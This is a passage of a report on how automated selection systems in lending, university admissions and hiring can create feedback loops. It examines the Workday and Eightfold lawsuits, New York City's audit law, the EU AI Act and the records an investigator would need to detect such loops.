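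The cause of any improvement is also unknown. Liu and colleagues note that the state didn't tell schools how to act on the scores or systematically record what help pupils received. In the version published in 2025, Perdomo and colleagues question whether individual predictions add much where inequality largely determines who drops out. They argue that the state could direct help just as well by looking at pupils' schools and districts.

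Unlike a lender, Wisconsin could learn the outcomes of pupils on both sides of the cutoff. A model retrained on those outcomes could still underestimate the risk for high-risk pupils, as in the college tutoring example, because successful help would have improved their results. The measured effect was small at most, so this distortion was probably small too.

### How lending and admissions differ

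| | Lending | Admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the label | Months or years of repayments | Months for a committee's decision, years for a degree |
| Later outcomes of rejected applicants | Often visible in credit reports | Held by whichever institution they attend |
| What applicants can change | Debts and payment habits | Essays quickly, grades slowly |

A university that waits four years for degree results will admit several more classes before it learns how the first one did. Lenders usually learn sooner. Blattner and Nelson followed applicants for two years, and Monedo could identify a bad loan after three months of missed payments. Lenders can therefore correct a model more often, but a mistake can also carry over into more rounds of lending.

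Rejected students' results are harder to use, even when a university can obtain them, because a student who struggles at one university might have done well at another with different teaching and grading. Credit reports are easier to compare, but they show least about people with no other debts, who also have the thinnest files.

How much applicants can adapt to a system depends on the features it uses as much as on the field. Upstart's model used both financial and educational data, and a borrower can pay down a credit card but can't change which university she attended. GRADE ignored applicants' personal statements because they did not help predict decisions, so polishing a statement could not raise an applicant's score. It did use recommendation letters, in which words such as "best", "award" and "research" predicted admission, while "good", "class" and "programming" predicted rejection.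 A professor who knew this could have raised a student's score by changing a few words in a letter.

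## What lawsuits and disclosure rules reveal

Relman Colfax could test Upstart's model because Upstart agreed to let it. Without such an agreement, outsiders learn about a selection system mainly from what judges order a company to hand over and what the law requires it to publish. Most of these lawsuits and rules concern discrimination, so they produce evidence about how groups of applicants fared, but rarely about how one model's decisions changed the data used to train the next.

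### The allegations against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that employers rejected him every time. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, some rejections came within an hour or outside business hours, so he infers that software made them.

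Two of Mobley's allegations describe feedback loops. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised both in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Mobley alleges that the algorithms train only on data about an employer's current staff, which would carry the make-up of that workforce into the next round of hiring. He also alleges that a feature called the Workday Assessment Connector can detect that an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. The employer's decisions would then serve as the labels, as the committee's did for GRADE.

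Workday disputes that it trains its AI on employers' workforces, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026). Its lawyers told Judge Lin that the Connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence. No court has found that either loop exists.

The plaintiffs could win without proving a feedback loop. On the age claim, they have to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. They could do all three even if nobody had ever retrained the model.

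Judge Lin ruled that the length and timing of Mobley's run of rejections, together with the alleged bias in the training data, made his claim plausible enough to proceed. But the run is weak evidence by itself. An applicant with a 3% chance at each job would be rejected 100 times in a row about 5% of the time, and Workday's customers have many applicants. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, count more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024.

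### Rulings on who is responsible

In July 2024 Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed. These concern practices that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group. She reasoned that Workday could be the employers' agent if they had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to its software. Workday would not be liable as an agent if the software only applied criteria that an employer had chosen, which she compared to an employer sorting applicants in a spreadsheet.

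In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, so applicants aged 40 and over could receive notice and join. Workday later argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants. Lin disagreed in March 2026, HR Dive reported, and in July refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

Judge Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026, described in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris, extended the case under California law. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Lin held that this was enough for claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, even for applicants who live elsewhere. Under that law, Workday can be liable for its own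 conduct whether or not the employers are liable for theirs. Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the tools infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools in its own hiring, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false and that its customers keep full control of hiring. The rulings so far decide which claims can go forward, and none is a finding that the software discriminated.

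Vendor liability affects what anyone can learn about feedback. A vendor that courts can hold directly liable has more reason to track what its models do across all its customers, although it may not have to share the results.

### What the plaintiffs have obtained

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided the main disputes over evidence on May 29, 2026. Three rows of this table come from her order, which Maatman, Brown and Underwood summarise in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

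| Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|
| List of Workday's customers | Workday supplied it in October 2025 |
| Workday's bias tests | Privileged, so Workday can withhold them |
| Customers' applicant data | Workday does not have to produce them |
| Reports on Workday's own workforce and its compliance as a federal contractor | Workday has to produce them |
| Applicants' ages | Missing from the data obtained, according to Workday |

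The bias tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman and his co-authors advise other companies to arrange their testing the same way. If companies follow that advice, their lawyers may hold the best evidence of how selection rates changed from one model to the next, and applicants may never see it.

The applicant data are unavailable for a different reason. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains that Workday stores the data, but its contracts make them the customers' property. The plaintiffs therefore have to ask employers one by one, and some have told them to ask Workday. The plaintiffs also started late. In January 2026, Judge Lin criticised their lawyers in *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026)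 for having sent no third-party subpoenas three months after receiving the customer list.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday contends that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those people, and that the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

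Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison shows little either way, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections have mostly received rejections, and by the plaintiffs' figures, employers made only about one offer for every 13 applications.

Those two sets of employers could still support a much better test. Suppose one employer interviewed 10% of younger applicants and 9% of older ones before it switched a feature on, and 10% and 7% afterwards. The impact ratio has fallen from 0.90 to 0.70. If the ratio stayed at 0.90 over the same period at similar employers that never used the feature, the feature is the likely cause. To look for a feedback loop, a researcher would check whether the ratio moved again after each retraining. An unchanged ratio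 would not rule out a loop, because the model may have already settled into a stable pattern.

This analysis requires the date each employer turned the feature on, the model version and the applicants' ages. Workday has acknowledged that it can see which customers have enabled AI features, and Judge Lin suggested using graduation years to estimate age. The public filings do not include a history of model versions.

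### Applicant profiles and the Eightfold lawsuit

A second case could show applicants what a system has recorded about them. In January 2026 job seekers sued Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). They allege that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and online activity, and gives applicants labels such as "team player" or "introvert", according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). They also allege that it holds data on over a billion workers and filters out low-ranked candidates before anyone reads their applications. Eightfold denies the allegations.

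The plaintiffs argue that these profiles are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that lets Americans see and correct their credit files. They complain that nobody told them about the reports or let them dispute the contents before rejecting them, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. It argues that the Act does not cover software that analyses information from applicants for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

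If the plaintiffs win, an employer that planned to reject someone because of such a report would first have to give her a copy. She could then check the features behind her score, including any mistakes that would otherwise affect her applications to other employers. The copy might also show whether her profile includes earlier applications and rejections, in which case past decisions could directly affect her future scores. But the report would cover only one person at one time, and would not show how Eightfold trained its model or how people with similar profiles performed once hired.

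### New York City's annual audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-known American rule requiring employers to publish figures on their hiring software. It covers tools that replace or substantially assist an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must examine the tool within the year before its use. For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, but the law doesn't set a ratio at which a tool fails.

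For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap among the top scorers, where employers make their decisions. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 520 from one group and 480 from the other score above the median. The published ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, 70 from the first group and 30 from the second, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

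In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software assists decisions enough for the law to apply. An employer with poor results has a reason to decide that the law does not apply, so the published ratios probably look better than the unpublished ones would.

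Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has done little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

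Full compliance would not reveal a feedback loop either. Two employers might both publish a ratio of 0.85 for 2026, though one had fallen from 0.95 over two years and the other had risen from 0.75. A series of summaries would show the difference, but an employer can take a summary down six months after it stops using the tool. The cause of a decline would also be unclear, because employers do not have to include in the summary when the vendor retrained the model or on what data. The ratio can also stay the same while fewer members of a group apply. If a group's applications fall from 1,000 one year to 500 the next, and the tool selects 10% each time, only the applicant count shows the change.

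### Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and mitigate any such loops. The Act's high-risk list includes systems for recruiting and selecting workers, assessing individuals' creditworthiness and deciding admission to education. The duty was to apply to these systems from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027.

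The Act does not define "continue to learn", but one of its recitals describes such systems as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. That clearly covers a model that updates itself after each decision. But a vendor that collects a year of results, trains a new model in its own offices and releases it as the next version can reasonably argue that its system does not learn after release. Most of the retraining in the theory of performative prediction is this periodic kind.

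Article 10 partly fills this gap. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for possible bias, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. This applies whether or not the system keeps learning after release, so a vendor that retrains once a year would still have to consider whether earlier decisions had shaped its data. Neither article requires the vendor to find out what happened to the people those decisions excluded.

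Article 15 also requires developers to declare how accurate their systems are. A regulator can compare groups' selection rates, because every applicant has a decision on file, but it cannot compare accuracy for rejected applicants. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and hires 100 people, 80 of whom do well. The employer's records don't show how many of the 900 rejected applicants would have done well. If none would have, the system found every good candidate. If all would have, it found 80 out of 980, or 8%.

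### US policy on disparate impact

Feedback loops rarely involve intent to discriminate. A lender whose model refuses a group because of a few unlucky early loans has not set out to discriminate, so a legal challenge would normally have to rely on disparate impact. The federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give them the lowest priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then instructed its staff to close pending charges that relied on disparate impact alone. A federal memo of June 2026 went further, arguing that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026).

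Title VII still covers disparate impact, which Congress added to the statute in 1991, so workers can sue over it, as Mobley has. But a private plaintiff has to fight in court for data that a federal investigator could demand.

The legal basis for disparate impact claims is weaker in credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact, and lenders have long faced such claims mainly because of the regulation that implements the Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes that regulation, began the process of removing disparate impact from it in November 2025. Mortgage applicants, but not personal loan applicants, can also use the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 covers disparate impact.

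California's rules on AI in hiring, which treat disparate impact as a form of discrimination, are in force, according to Holland & Hart's *California’s AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect*. Colorado passed a broader law, but the company xAI challenged it and the Justice Department joined the challenge. A judge suspended enforcement in April 2026, after both sides said the legislature might replace or amend the law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*.

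### The records that would expose a loop

An investigator would need five kinds of record, covering several versions of the model and linked by applicant. Existing rules require parts of the first four. California comes closest in hiring, because employers there must keep data from automated decision systems for four years. That includes data used to develop or customise a system for a particular employer, though a vendor's general training data may fall outside the rule. No rule in the table requires an employer, lender or university to find out how the people it rejected later fared.

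| Record | What it would show | Current or coming requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Model version that scored each applicant, with its dates of use | Whether results changed when the model did | US mortgage lenders report the name and version of the credit-score model they used. The EU will require version histories from December 2027 |
| Sources of training data, including any earlier decisions | Whether the system's own choices became its training data | California, for data specific to one employer. The EU from December 2027 |
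| Features of every applicant, including those rejected | Whether the applicant pool changed, and whom the model no longer learns about | Federal rules require employers to keep job applications for one year and lenders to keep consumer credit applications for 25 months. California requires four years for hiring |
| Score, cutoff and final decision, including any human override | Which outcomes the system prevented anyone from seeing | California, for hiring data. US mortgage lenders report their decisions on applications |
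| Later outcomes, such as repayment, job performance or grades | Whether the model was right | None for rejected applicants |
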